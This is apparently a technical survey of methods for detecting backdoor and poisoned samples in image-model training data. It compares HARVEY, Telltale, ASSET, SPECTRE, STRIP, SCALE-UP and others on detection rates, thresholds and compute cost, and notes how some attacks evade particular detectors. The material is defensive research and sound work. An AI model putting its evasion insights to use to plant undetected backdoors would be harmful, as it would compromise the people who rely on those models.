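The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defence. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for the label-consistent attack, which altered half of the target class. ABL makes the model unlearn the samples with the lowest loss, D-ST picks out samples whose features change most when the image changes, and CBD trains a model to differ from a backdoored one.

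| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Blended | 100% | 6.6% | 99.9% | 55.5% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 0.8% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | 100% | 6.3% | 83.2% | 22.0% | 69.1% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 55.8% | 15.3% | 99.7% | 32.7% | 1.2% |

HARVEY is the only one of these defences that works against every attack. It found at least 98.5% of the backdoor samples in each of these datasets, but many of the samples it removed were clean. For the patch, only 55.7% of the removed samples carried the trigger. The dataset had 5,000 backdoor samples, so HARVEY also discarded nearly 4,000 clean images, about 9% of all the clean images. The final model's accuracy still fell by only half a percentage point, from 93.8% to 93.3%. On a dataset with no backdoor samples,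 accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points.

An attacker could try to make some clean samples as easy to learn as the backdoor samples. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested this, HARVEY discarded more clean data and accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, but the attack success rate never exceeded 2.6%.

None of their tests used a source-specific backdoor, which is an important gap. Gao, Peng and colleagues plotted losses for one such attack and found that backdoor samples often had higher losses than clean ones. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, they always did. A method that starts by looking for backdoor samples among those with the lowest loss might therefore begin with mostly clean ones.

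### Telltale: the pattern of losses over time

Gao, Peng and colleagues respond by looking at how each sample's loss changes during training instead of how low it is. Their method, Telltale, trains an ordinary model on the suspect data, records every sample's loss after each epoch, and then processes these records in four steps.

Telltale keeps only the part of each record after the validation loss has levelled off. In a run of 120 epochs with the patch trigger, it kept the epochs from the 93rd onwards. By then the model has largely learned both tasks, and the remaining fluctuations differ more clearly between clean and backdoor samples. Truncating the records raised the share of backdoor samples found from 90.2% to 99.9% and lowered the FPR from 2.13% to 0.17%.

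An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, learns to compress each record into a shorter list of numbers and reconstruct the record from that list. This removes some of the random noise.

**Conversion to frequencies.** A Fourier transform describes a sequence as a sum of waves:

X_k = Σ_t z_t e^(−2πikt/T)

Here z_t is the t-th number in the compressed record, T is how many numbers there are, and i is the imaginary unit. Each X_k has an amplitude, which is the strength of wave k, and a phase, which is the wave's position. The sequences (0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) have the same average, but their amplitudes are (1.2, 0, 0.8, 0) and (1.2, 0, 0, 0), so the transform isolates the first sequence's fluctuation in a single number, 0.8.

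Telltale groups the results with DBSCAN, as CCA-UD does, so the number of clusters can vary. A clean dataset should produce one cluster, and backdoor samples should fall outside the main one. Handling clean datasets correctly matters because most datasets are clean. When Gao, Peng and colleagues used 2-means instead, they flagged 51% of the samples in a clean dataset.

The method depends heavily on its processing steps. Without the Fourier transform, the TPR fell to 83.3% and the FPR rose to 40.1%. Without the compression, the TPR was 85.2% and the FPR was 35.3%.

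It is not entirely clear why the transform helps so much. A Fourier transform multiplies the distances between all sequences by the same factor, so it cannot separate two groups any better by itself. The benefit may come from splitting the result into amplitude and phase. It may also come partly from the change in scale, because DBSCAN uses a fixed radius to decide which samples are neighbours.

Gao, Peng and colleagues state that Telltale detected at least 95.52% of backdoor samples in all their evaluations, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%, but several of their own tests fall outside these limits.

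| Test | Backdoor samples detected | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| CIFAR-10, no backdoor samples | – | 1.24% |
| ImageNet with 1,000 classes, source-specific | 98.65% | 0.75% |
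| Spoken digits | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Estimating age from a face | 100% | 0.04% |

Despite small exceptions, the results are strong for a method without clean reference data. The age test is unusual because the model predicts a number instead of a class. Most activation detectors examine one class at a time, so they cannot be applied directly to such a task, but a detector that uses loss can be, since every training sample has one.

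Many of the missed samples may also be harmless. Telltale missed 67 WaNet samples, and the model did not assign 40 of these to the target class.

Gao, Peng and colleagues compared Telltale with CT and ASSET, two detectors that change the training process to make backdoor samples stand out. CT mixes the suspect data with randomly labeled clean images, which prevent the model from learning the normal classes and leave the trigger as the main pattern it can still learn. ASSET, which also needs clean data, trains the model to have a low loss on clean samples and a high loss on backdoor samples. The table gives each method's TPR and FPR on CIFAR-10.

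| Test | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.72% / 1.46% | 12.00% / 8.31% | 95.52% / 0.61% |
| Source-specific | 73.38% / 37.52% | 96.80% / 2.35% | 97.55% / 0.45% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 65.34% / 24.61% | 93.45% / 4.90% | 95.33% / 1.97% |
| No backdoor samples (FPR only) | 37.02% | 6.59% | 1.24% |

Telltale does best in every test, even though the other two methods had clean data. The differences in false positive rate matter especially when the dataset is clean. ASSET would discard about 18,500 of 50,000 harmless images, CT about 3,300 and Telltale about 620.

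Telltale can clean a training set but cannot screen inputs to a deployed model, because a new input has no record of losses. The defender must train a model, save every sample's loss throughout training, and then train the LSTM. It is unclear how well the method would withstand an attacker who knows about it, because the only evasive attack in the tests, Adaptive-Blend, tries to hide backdoor samples among clean activations and does not aim to make their losses fluctuate like those of clean samples.

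## What must a detector assume when no sample is known to be clean?

A detector without clean reference data must make assumptions about the data or the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that these assumptions are unavoidable because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

### Triggers and natural features

Robust statistics studies datasets that an adversary has partly replaced. Its guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data, for example that they roughly follow a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

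Ordinary features can also work as triggers. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in another picture. Sometimes an attacker does not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

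Suppose two training sets are identical, but the cats really wore hats in one and an attacker pasted the hats on in the other. A detector computes its answer from the images and labels, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them.

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They use a classical result, Le Cam's bound, to argue that a perfect detector exists. For two distributions, the smallest possible error of any detector is

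½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If triggered images never occur naturally, TV is 1 and the error is 0. At a TV of 0.8, the error would be at least 10%.

The two arguments are compatible because Le Cam's bound shows only that a good detector exists. Finding it requires information about both distributions, and the defender has only a mixture of them. Hats also occur in natural photographs, so they violate the condition that the distributions never overlap. Pan and colleagues use clean samples to search for their detector.

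### What existing detectors assume

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* identifies four assumptions behind earlier defences, each of which can fail:

- Latent separability holds, which an informed attacker can prevent.
- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size. The hats do not fit this description.
- Backdoor samples do not help the model classify clean data. Clean-label samples can help, because they are real examples of the target class.
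- Common features are enough to classify clean data well, so a model can safely ignore anything as rare as the trigger. Real datasets contain many rare features that matter for accuracy.

A detector that uses output consistency does not need latent separability, but it must assume that a trigger survives changes that would disrupt the features of a clean image. Some natural features survive these changes too, such as the yellow patch in Pal and colleagues' cat photograph and the blond hair that Cognitive Distillation picked out.

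Activation signals have the same problem with unusual but harmless subgroups. CCA-UD tries to exclude these by adding a cluster's features to images from other classes and checking whether the predictions change. Tennis balls would probably look like a trigger in this test, since adding them to other images also changes the predictions to their class. Both kinds of signal therefore detect features that act like triggers, and the defender needs other information to decide whether someone planted them.

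### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes an assumption tied to the success of the attack: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears. Let g(k) be the average output of models on a sample with the feature, when their training data include exactly k other samples with it. The output is the margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the sample's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such sample:

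s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more picture of a rare dog breed does a lot to help a model recognise that breed, while one more picture with grass in it makes little difference.

If p training samples carry the trigger, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for every other feature that appears in p samples. Here α is the share of the dataset used to train each model, and δ is a positive number.

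The justification is that a successful attack must raise g from a low value with no backdoor samples to a high value with all p of them, so the trigger must be strong at some point in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the attacker's trigger instead.

However, the trigger may not be strong at αp, where the assumption applies. Suppose the margin rises steadily from −4 to 6 over the first 800 backdoor samples and then stops rising. The strength is 10/800, or 0.0125, at 750 samples and zero at 1,250.

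A similar problem arose in an experiment with 2,500 backdoor samples. When each model was trained on half of the data, which included about 1,250 backdoor samples, the estimated strength of the trigger separated backdoor from clean samples with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training on 30% of the data raised this to 0.993. The researchers diagnosed the problem by examining samples they knew were poisoned, which a defender cannot do.

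Their detector looks for a group of training samples that strongly support one another:

1. Train 100,000 models on random subsets of the data.
2. For each sample, fit a linear formula that predicts the models' output on it from the training samples they had. Each weight estimates how much one sample helps the model with another.
3. Search for groups with the largest total weights. The search tries several group sizes, starts from 1,000 random groups for each size, and swaps samples for as long as this improves the total.
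4. Score each sample by how often it ends up in these groups, with less weight for larger groups.
5. Remove the 10% of samples with the highest scores.

The best possible group provably consists of exactly the backdoor samples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than other features and the linear formulas are accurate. Finding this group is computationally infeasible and requires knowing its size, so an approximate search is necessary, which the proof does not cover.

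In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the scores had AUROCs between 0.744 and 0.955. After removal and retraining, the models classified at least 83.1% of triggered images correctly in every test. In one test with a 1.5% poisoning rate, this figure was 19.9% without a defence, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 85.1% after the new method. ISPL, an earlier method that assumes backdoor samples do not help with clean data, did slightly better in six of the eight tests but reached only 71.3% in another.

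The final step discards many clean images. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, CIFAR-10 contains 750 backdoor samples, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images are clean. In the test with 2,500 backdoor samples discussed above, the researchers removed 20% because they knew there were more backdoor samples, which a defender would not know.

### Choosing a threshold

A defender must use the scores to decide which samples to remove. One way is to assume a poisoning rate, as Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE do when they remove 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of backdoor samples. If the defender assumes a maximum of 500 in the target class but there are 1,500, these methods remove 750 samples and leave at least 750 backdoor samples, about ten times as many as Turner and colleagues needed for the patch attack. Pan and colleagues argue that a defender can rarely estimate the rate accurately.

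SPECTRE does not need clean data. Sources disagree on this, but in the original paper by Hayase and colleagues, its robust estimator works on the suspect data alone. Pan and colleagues gave SPECTRE 1,000 clean images in their comparison, but they describe the methods given clean images as either relying on clean data or able to benefit from it.

A fixed cut-off removes the need to guess the poisoning rate, but its effect varies between datasets and attacks. When Pal and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to plain SPC, it flagged about 18% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 4–7% on Tiny ImageNet and 15–16% on ImageNet200. Its TPR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 4.2% for Adaptive-Blend to 93.7% for the label-consistent attack. Mask-aware SPC also uses a fixed cut-off, zero, though this value follows from how the score counts matches.

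Class sizes also matter. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one class of handwritten digits larger than the other nine. SCALE-UP's false positive rate was 17.5% when that class was twice as large and 84.3% when it was 100 times as large. At 200 times, it flagged almost no samples, clean or triggered.

Clustering sets the cut-off from the data, but it can find the wrong groups. Pan and colleagues considered fitting two normal distributions to their scores, one for clean samples and one for backdoor samples. When there are few backdoor samples, the fit tends to split the clean samples into two groups instead.

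Their alternative fits one normal distribution to the lower-scoring half of the samples. It then flags samples whose scores are so high that their density under this distribution is below 10⁻⁶. This rule needs no samples known to be clean, but it assumes that at most half of the dataset is poisoned.

Pan and colleagues say the cut-off keeps more than 99.99% of the fitted distribution, but the lower half of a set of scores is less spread out than the whole. If the clean scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the lower half would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 and an average about 0.8 below that of all the clean scores. The cut-off would then be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average of all the clean scores and flag about 1% of clean samples, which is still a low false positive rate.

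A defender could also calibrate the threshold on unrelated images, such as public photographs of other subjects. This would give the intended FPR only if those images scored like the clean images in the suspect dataset, which is unlikely. A model's predictions may be less stable on unfamiliar images, which would make clean images from the dataset look suspiciously stable by comparison. With an activation signal, unfamiliar images may lie far from every class, so a threshold set on them would be too high and backdoor samples would pass. The defender could not measure either error without clean images from the same source as the dataset.

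### Why most flagged images can be clean

Even a detector with a high TPR may flag mostly clean images when backdoor samples are rare. The share of flagged images that really are backdoor samples is called precision:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the poisoning rate. The table applies Pal and colleagues' results for mask-aware SPC to a dataset of 50,000 images. The first column uses the patch attack and the second uses Adaptive-Blend. The last column assumes that the FPR would stay at 12% without an attack, which Pal and colleagues did not test.

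| | 10% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor samples | 5,000 | 150 | 0 |
| Clean images | 45,000 | 49,850 | 50,000 |
| TPR | 100% | 90.4% | – |
| FPR | 15.6% | 12% | 12% |
| Backdoor samples flagged | 5,000 | 136 | 0 |
| Clean images flagged | 7,020 | 5,982 | 6,000 |
| Precision | 42% | 2% | 0% |

At the lower poisoning rate, a person would have to check about 45 flagged images for every backdoor sample found. The false positive rate would have to fall from 12% to about 0.27% for half of the flagged images to be backdoor samples.

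The number of flagged images is also weak evidence of whether there was an attack. The method flags 6,118 images in the second column and 6,000 in the third. Pal and colleagues report that the FPR has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points between runs, or about 700 images, so a difference of 118 could easily be due to chance.

### When the dataset has no backdoor samples

If there was no attack, every flagged image is a false alarm, and the number of false alarms depends on the decision rule. Removing the top 10% always discards 5,000 of 50,000 images. A threshold of 0.5 on plain SPC would discard about 9,000 if its usual false positive rate on CIFAR-10 held. Splitting a class with 2-means always produces a second cluster, whereas the density-based clustering in Telltale can leave nearly all samples in one.

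Even a cautious threshold may flag many clean samples, as ASSET shows. By the calculation above, Pan and colleagues' rule should flag about 1% of a clean dataset if the scores are roughly normal, but Gao, Peng and colleagues found that it flagged 37%. This is probably because ASSET trains a model to give suspicious samples high scores, and may do this to clean samples if there are no backdoor samples.

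### What a few clean samples add

A defender without trusted data might first try to find some clean samples in the suspect dataset. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a random selection of 1,000 images would contain about 100 backdoor samples, but a method that ranks samples can do better. Pal and colleagues tested Meta-Sift, which picks out the samples most likely to be clean. It was accurate when selecting a small share of the clean samples but less accurate when selecting 80% or more. Finding some clean samples is easier than finding every backdoor sample because clean samples far outnumber backdoor samples. However, the selected samples are only probably clean, and the methods below assume that their clean samples contain no backdoor samples.

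ASSET, by Pan and colleagues, uses 1,000 clean images, without labels, to train a model in two opposing steps. The first step lowers a loss on the clean images, and the second raises a loss on the suspect data. For clean samples in the suspect data, the two steps roughly cancel out, because these samples resemble the images used in the first step. Only the second step has much effect on backdoor samples, so they end up with a higher loss.

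The loss for the first step is the variance of the model's class scores:

L = (1/C) Σ_i (f_i − f̄)²

Here C is the number of classes, f_i is the score for class i and f̄ is the average score. Scores of (2, 2, 2) give a loss of 0, while scores of (6, 0, 0) give a loss of 8. The loss doesn't use labels, so the method also works on unlabelled training data. When the suspect data have labels, the second step uses cross-entropy loss instead.

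The basic method works poorly when backdoor samples are rare, since most batches of suspect data then contain few or none. It also works poorly on attacks that take many rounds of training to learn, because the model may memorise which images are in the trusted set. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop in which a small network learns to distinguish activations of the trusted images from those of the suspect data. The second step uses only the samples this network scores as most suspicious.

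On CIFAR-10, ASSET caught an average of 95.8% of the backdoor samples across seven attacks and wrongly flagged an average of 1.5% of the clean samples. It found 92% of the 25 backdoor samples in the Narcissus attack, while none of the seven other detectors found more than 12%. When Pan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of the patch attack from 0.05% to 50%, ASSET never missed more than 17 backdoor samples.

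Lin and colleagues obtained weaker results. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, ASSET's true positive rate ranged from 52.9% to 93.0% across ten attacks, and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 21.3%.

Clean samples can also guarantee a detector's false positive rate. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) screens inputs to a deployed model using 1,000 clean samples and the model's activations. The method needs no access to the training data, but the samples must come from the same distribution as the clean inputs.

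Their method draws on conformal prediction, which compares the score of a new input with those of the clean samples. The defender chooses the highest acceptable FPR, α, and an acceptable probability, δ, that the true FPR exceeds it. The threshold λ is the value at which

F(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of clean samples and F(λ) is the share of them that score at or below λ. The square root is a safety margin for chance variation in the clean samples. With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, it is about 4.3%. For a maximum FPR of 10%, the threshold is therefore the value that 5.7% of the clean samples exceed.

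The guarantee applies only if α is larger than the margin. With 1,000 clean samples, the defender cannot guarantee an FPR below about 4.3%. With 100, the limit rises to about 13.6%, and guaranteeing 1% would take more than 18,000. A smaller clean set may still work well in practice, but without this guarantee.

The guarantee does not depend on how well the score separates the two groups, so even a detector that flagged inputs at random could meet it. Xian and colleagues point out that they cannot prove anything about the true positive rate without assumptions about the backdoor samples, which agrees with the argument of *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*.

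Their own score measures how far an input's activations r are from the average μ of the clean samples:

s = (r − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (r − μ), where M = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I

S is the covariance of the clean activations, d is the number of dimensions and I is the identity matrix. Estimates from few samples are unstable, so the setting β, between 0 and 1, makes the variances in different directions more alike. The AUROC was at least 0.92 for all ten attacks on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, it fell to 0.71 for a source-specific backdoor and 0.76 for SIG, a clean-label attack.

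**RPP.** Lin and colleagues' detector cleans a training set by adding random noise to each image. It needs about 100 clean images and a model trained on the suspect data, but it uses only the model's output probabilities. The score is

ΔP(x) = (1/J) Σ_j max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + ε_j)|

where p_k is the probability of class k, ε_j is random noise and J is the number of noisy copies, usually three. Suppose the largest changes in any class's probability are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 for a truck with a trigger. Its score is 0.02. A clean truck with changes of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.6. Low scores are suspicious, since they mean the prediction is unusually stable.

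With 100 clean images and α = 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of their scores. A new clean image's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101 scores, so its chance of being among the lowest six is 6/101, or 5.9%. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' bound of α + 1/(n + 1).

The bound holds on average over possible sets of clean images, but the true FPR for a particular set can be higher. It would exceed 10% for about one set in 17. Lin and colleagues checked the bound in 300 repetitions and report a 95th percentile of 4.0% to 5.5% for this setting. These figures are hard to reconcile with the theoretical 95th percentile of about 10%, so they may be averages instead.

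In the main tests on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, the TPR was between 89.0% and 98.8%, but the FPR was above 6% for seven of the ten attacks and reached 19.6% for Narcissus. A likely reason for the high FPR is that the model was trained on the images under inspection but not on the trusted ones. Models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so clean training images may look unusually stable. The check with 300 repetitions avoided this problem by using held-out images for both calibration and testing.

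Lin and colleagues also present a certificate that triggers above a certain size will be detected, but their proof does not establish this. It derives a minimum for ΔP, but guaranteed detection requires a maximum below the threshold. The proof therefore shows that any detected trigger must be at least a certain size, not that every trigger that large will be detected. A defender could not calculate the size limit anyway, because the formula depends on the trigger and the target class.

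## What do the signals cost, and what access do they need?

A defender may lack more than clean data. A company that rents a model through a web service usually sees only the model's answers, so it can't use activation signals. Computing time also matters, because some detectors run the model once per image and others more than a hundred times.

### Access to the model

SCALE-UP and TeCo need only the predicted label, which any classification service returns. STRIP and RPP need the probability of each class. Activation signals need the values computed inside the network, so the defender generally needs a copy of the model.

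Detectors that use the same type of signal can need different levels of access. IBD-PSC measures how stable the output is, but the defender must be able to change the model's parameters. Mask-aware SPC and Cognitive Distillation also need access to the parameters, because they fit their masks by gradient descent, which works backwards through the network. Telltale and HARVEY need control of the whole training run, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot use them.

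A person who downloads a model has all its parameters but often none of its training data. *DeDe* (2024) addresses this case for image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. The defender trains a decoder network to reconstruct images from their embeddings, and treats a bad reconstruction as a sign of a trigger.

*DetectViT* points out that detectors which compare labels cannot check a model that writes captions, since captions do not come from a fixed list. It also points out that detectors which read an encoder's embeddings miss a backdoor in the classification layer after the encoder, because the embeddings of triggered images then look normal.

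### One input or a pool

Spectral Signatures needs a pool of samples, because it can't compute a class average or a direction of greatest variance from a single image. SCALE-UP and TeCo can test an image without any others, because they compare the model's outputs on altered copies of that image. STRIP also tests one input at a time, but it needs other images to overlay on it.

An activation signal can work this way too. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into 256 squares, covers them one by one in random order, and records the embedding at each step. The embedding of a triggered image should barely change until the trigger stops working and then jump, so the detector flags an image whose embeddings form more than one cluster. It needs no other images, but it uses the first three quarters of the sequence, so it runs the encoder about 192 times per image.

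### Cleaning 50,000 images

Spectral Signatures runs the model once on each training image, which is called a forward pass, and then does some matrix arithmetic for each class. A training set the size of CIFAR-10 requires 50,000 forward passes. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 activations at its last hidden layer, so the activations for one class form a table of 5,000 by 512 numbers.

The arithmetic adds little computation to the forward passes. Computing the covariance of such a table takes 5,000 × 512², or about 1.3 billion, multiplications, and finding the top direction takes few more. One forward pass through ResNet-18 takes about 0.56 billion, so all ten classes together require about as much computation as 23 passes. With 4,096 activations per image, as in Hayase and colleagues' tests of SPECTRE, the ten covariances would require as much as about 1,500 passes, which is still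 only 3% of the 50,000.

Output-consistency signals instead need more passes per image. SPC with 11 multipliers needs 12, one for the original and one for each of the 11 copies.

| Work on 50,000 images | Approximate forward passes |
|---|---|
| Activation signal | 50,000 |
| IBD-PSC, 5 amplified models | 300,000 |
| SPC, 11 multipliers | 600,000 |
| TeCo, at most | 3.8 million |
| STRIP, 100 overlays | 5 million |
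| Cognitive Distillation, 100 steps | 10 million |
| Training the model for 200 epochs | 30 million |

The last two rows express backward computation as an equivalent number of forward passes. A pass takes roughly twice as much computation when fitting a mask to an image, and roughly three times as much in a training step.

Some of these totals could be reduced. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that ten overlays were enough to separate clean from triggered traffic signs without error, though they tried only one trigger. With ten overlays, STRIP would need about 550,000 passes, slightly fewer than SPC.

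TeCo rarely needs the maximum of 75 corrupted copies per image, because it stops raising the severity of a corruption once the label changes. In the earlier example, the clean truck would take 52 copies and the triggered one 47. Liu and colleagues also tried severity limits from 1 to 5. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC for the convolutional network stayed at 0.918. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 0.884 across the five limits, compared with 0.920 at the full limit, so lowering the limit can make detection worse.

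Mask-aware SPC needs more compute than plain SPC because it rescores the whole dataset in each of its four rounds. The scoring takes over 2 million passes, and adjusting the mask adds more work.

A defender who starts with only a dataset has to train a model on it before computing either kind of signal, and this training takes up most of the total computation. Tran and colleagues train a model first, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* does the same for program code, and *IBD-PSC* includes this step in its procedure for cleaning a training set.

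With training included, an activation signal requires about 30 million passes and STRIP about 35 million, which is 17% more rather than the 100 times more it requires when training is excluded. Training a replacement model on the cleaned data adds 30 million passes to both and narrows the difference to 8%. The number of passes is therefore a weak reason to prefer activations for cleaning, unless a suitable model already exists.

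The number of passes matters much more for screening, where the model is already in use. A service that receives a million images a day would run 6 million passes a day using SCALE-UP with five multipliers, and 101 million using STRIP with 100 overlays.

### Why a reported slowdown can be small

Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP makes prediction only about 5% slower, even though it runs the model on several images instead of one. The slowdown was small because they processed one input at a time on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor (GPU), with all the brightened copies in the same batch. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, and a single CIFAR-10 image keeps only part of it busy, so the copies used capacity that would otherwise have been idle. The GPU still did at least six times as much work as it would have done for the original image alone.

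If a busy service's batches are already full of different customers' images, adding five copies of each image would cut the number of customers it can serve to about a sixth. Batching the copies also requires control over how the model runs, so people who use SCALE-UP on someone else's model may have to send and pay for each copy as a separate request.

Batching also speeds up STRIP. On a Tesla K80 GPU, Gao, Xu and colleagues measured 6.125 milliseconds for ten overlays, including 0.1 milliseconds to blend the images, and 4.63 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. They report that STRIP takes 1.32 times as long as an ordinary prediction, but this counts only the overlays. If the system predicted the original image separately, the total would be 10.755 milliseconds, or 2.3 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

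IBD-PSC cannot save time in quite the same way. SCALE-UP sends several images through one model, while IBD-PSC sends one image through several models, each with its own parameters. Hou, Feng and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off with an equation:

M_d × T_d = n × M_s × T_s

M_s and T_s are the memory and time for ordinary prediction, M_d and T_d are the memory and time for the defence, and n is the number of amplified models, usually five. Suppose ordinary prediction takes 1 gigabyte and 10 milliseconds. The defender can load all five amplified models at once and get an answer in 10 milliseconds with 5 gigabytes, or load them one at a time and get it in 50 milliseconds with 1 gigabyte.

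Hou, Feng and colleagues based their timings on the faster arrangement, in which the amplified models are prepared in advance and run at the same time on different machines. They call the extra time negligible, but this is true only if the defender has the extra hardware. Disk space is less of a problem, since the defender can store only the original model and recreate the others by multiplying a few parameters.

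### Measured times on vision transformers

*DetectViT* also compares the speed of six detectors on models that use transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compute how much attention to give each one. The table gives the average time per image in seconds, measured over 100 test images on a single RTX 4090 GPU. DeiT-T and DeiT-S classify images, CLIP matches images with text, and LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images and writes captions.

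| Detector | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 2.509 | 4.292 | 1.845 | – |
| PatchProcessing (drops and shuffles patches) | 0.669 | 0.693 | 0.826 | – |
| BackdoorIDS | 0.173 | 0.198 | 0.256 | 3.346 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.070 | – |
| DeDe | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.103 | 0.606 |
| DetectViT | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.023 |

At these speeds, checking 50,000 images one at a time on DeiT-T would take about 35 hours with TeCo, 20 minutes with SCALE-UP and 10 minutes with DetectViT.

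The number of passes doesn't predict these times well. BackdoorIDS runs the encoder about 192 times per image, more than twice TeCo's maximum, but takes at most 14% as long because it processes the masked copies in parallel. TeCo spends much of its time preparing images before the model runs, since blurring an image takes far more computation than brightening it. It may also be slower because it waits for the model's prediction at one severity before trying the next.

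DetectViT is fast because it uses attention weights that the model computes anyway. Most of its measured time is the model's own forward pass, so it adds less time than the measurement suggests. However, some fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, so a defender who uses one would have to switch to a slower version.

We can check SCALE-UP's 5% figure against the same measurements. If DetectViT takes about as long as one forward pass, SCALE-UP took about twice as long as ordinary prediction on the DeiT models and about four times as long on CLIP. These networks process larger images than CIFAR-10's, which leaves less of the GPU idle. Differences in the detectors' implementations may also contribute.

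DeDe's times don't include training its decoder, which happens once for each encoder. This training is easy to justify for a service that screens millions of images, but harder to justify for someone who wants to check a few hundred.

A slow detector can add relatively little time when the model is also slow. In their own tests, also on an RTX 4090, Huang and colleagues found that BackdoorIDS took 3.2 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, which took 9.9 seconds to respond. They consider this increase of about a third acceptable. *DetectViT* reports that on CLIP, BackdoorIDS takes about 16 times as long as a forward pass.

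All these times are rough. Largely the same researchers ran both sets of tests on the same type of GPU, but DeDe took 0.99 seconds on LLaVA-1.5 in the first set and 0.61 in the second. They also developed two of the six detectors, BackdoorIDS and DetectViT. Large gaps, such as the one between TeCo and SCALE-UP, are unlikely to disappear in other tests, but differences of a few hundredths of a second could disappear.

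### Access and cost by detector

The pass counts in this table include the original prediction. The one-time costs leave out training a model on the suspect data, which every method needs when the task is to clean a training set.

| Detector | Access | Passes per sample | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | Predicted labels | 6 with 5 multipliers, 12 with 11 | None |
| TeCo | Predicted labels | Up to 76 | None |
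| STRIP | Class probabilities | 11 with 10 overlays, 101 with 100 | Scoring clean images to set the threshold |
| IBD-PSC | Parameters | 6 | About 1,000 passes to choose layers |
| Mask-aware SPC | Parameters and the whole dataset | At least 45 | Fitting one mask to the dataset |
| Cognitive Distillation | Parameters | About 100 forward and 100 backward | Scoring other images to set the threshold |
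| Spectral Signatures | Activations and the whole dataset | 1 | One decomposition per class |
| Activation Clustering | Activations and the whole dataset | 1 | One clustering per class |
| BackdoorIDS | Embeddings | About 192 | None |
| DeDe | Embeddings | Encoder and decoder | Training the decoder |
| DetectViT | Attention weights | 1 | Scoring 64–128 unrelated images |
| Telltale | The whole training run | One recorded loss per epoch | Training an LSTM on the losses |

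## Which attacks escape which signal?

An attack escapes a detector by removing a regularity that the detector relies on. An ordinary patch keeps these regularities because it stays in one place, determines the model's output on almost any picture and gives backdoor samples distinctive activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested STRIP and four activation detectors on a patch in CIFAR-10, and each caught every backdoor sample.

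The detectors were also tested on ten other attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs. Each attack was run at the lowest poisoning rate found that still gave a high attack success rate, since attackers prefer low rates. A detector counts as successful if its true positive rate (TPR) is above 80%.

### Low poisoning rates

Detectors that look for a second group in a class work less well at low poisoning rates. STRIP scores each sample separately, so it depends less on the number of backdoor samples. Against the Trojan patch on CIFAR-10, STRIP caught every backdoor sample, Spectral Signatures caught 18% and Activation Clustering caught none. SPECTRE and SCAn also caught all of them, so a detector with a better model of clean data could still find the backdoor samples from the activations.

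Yuan, Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 10% down to 0.5% in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025). At 0.5%, Activation Clustering and SCAn detected almost none of the poisoned samples.

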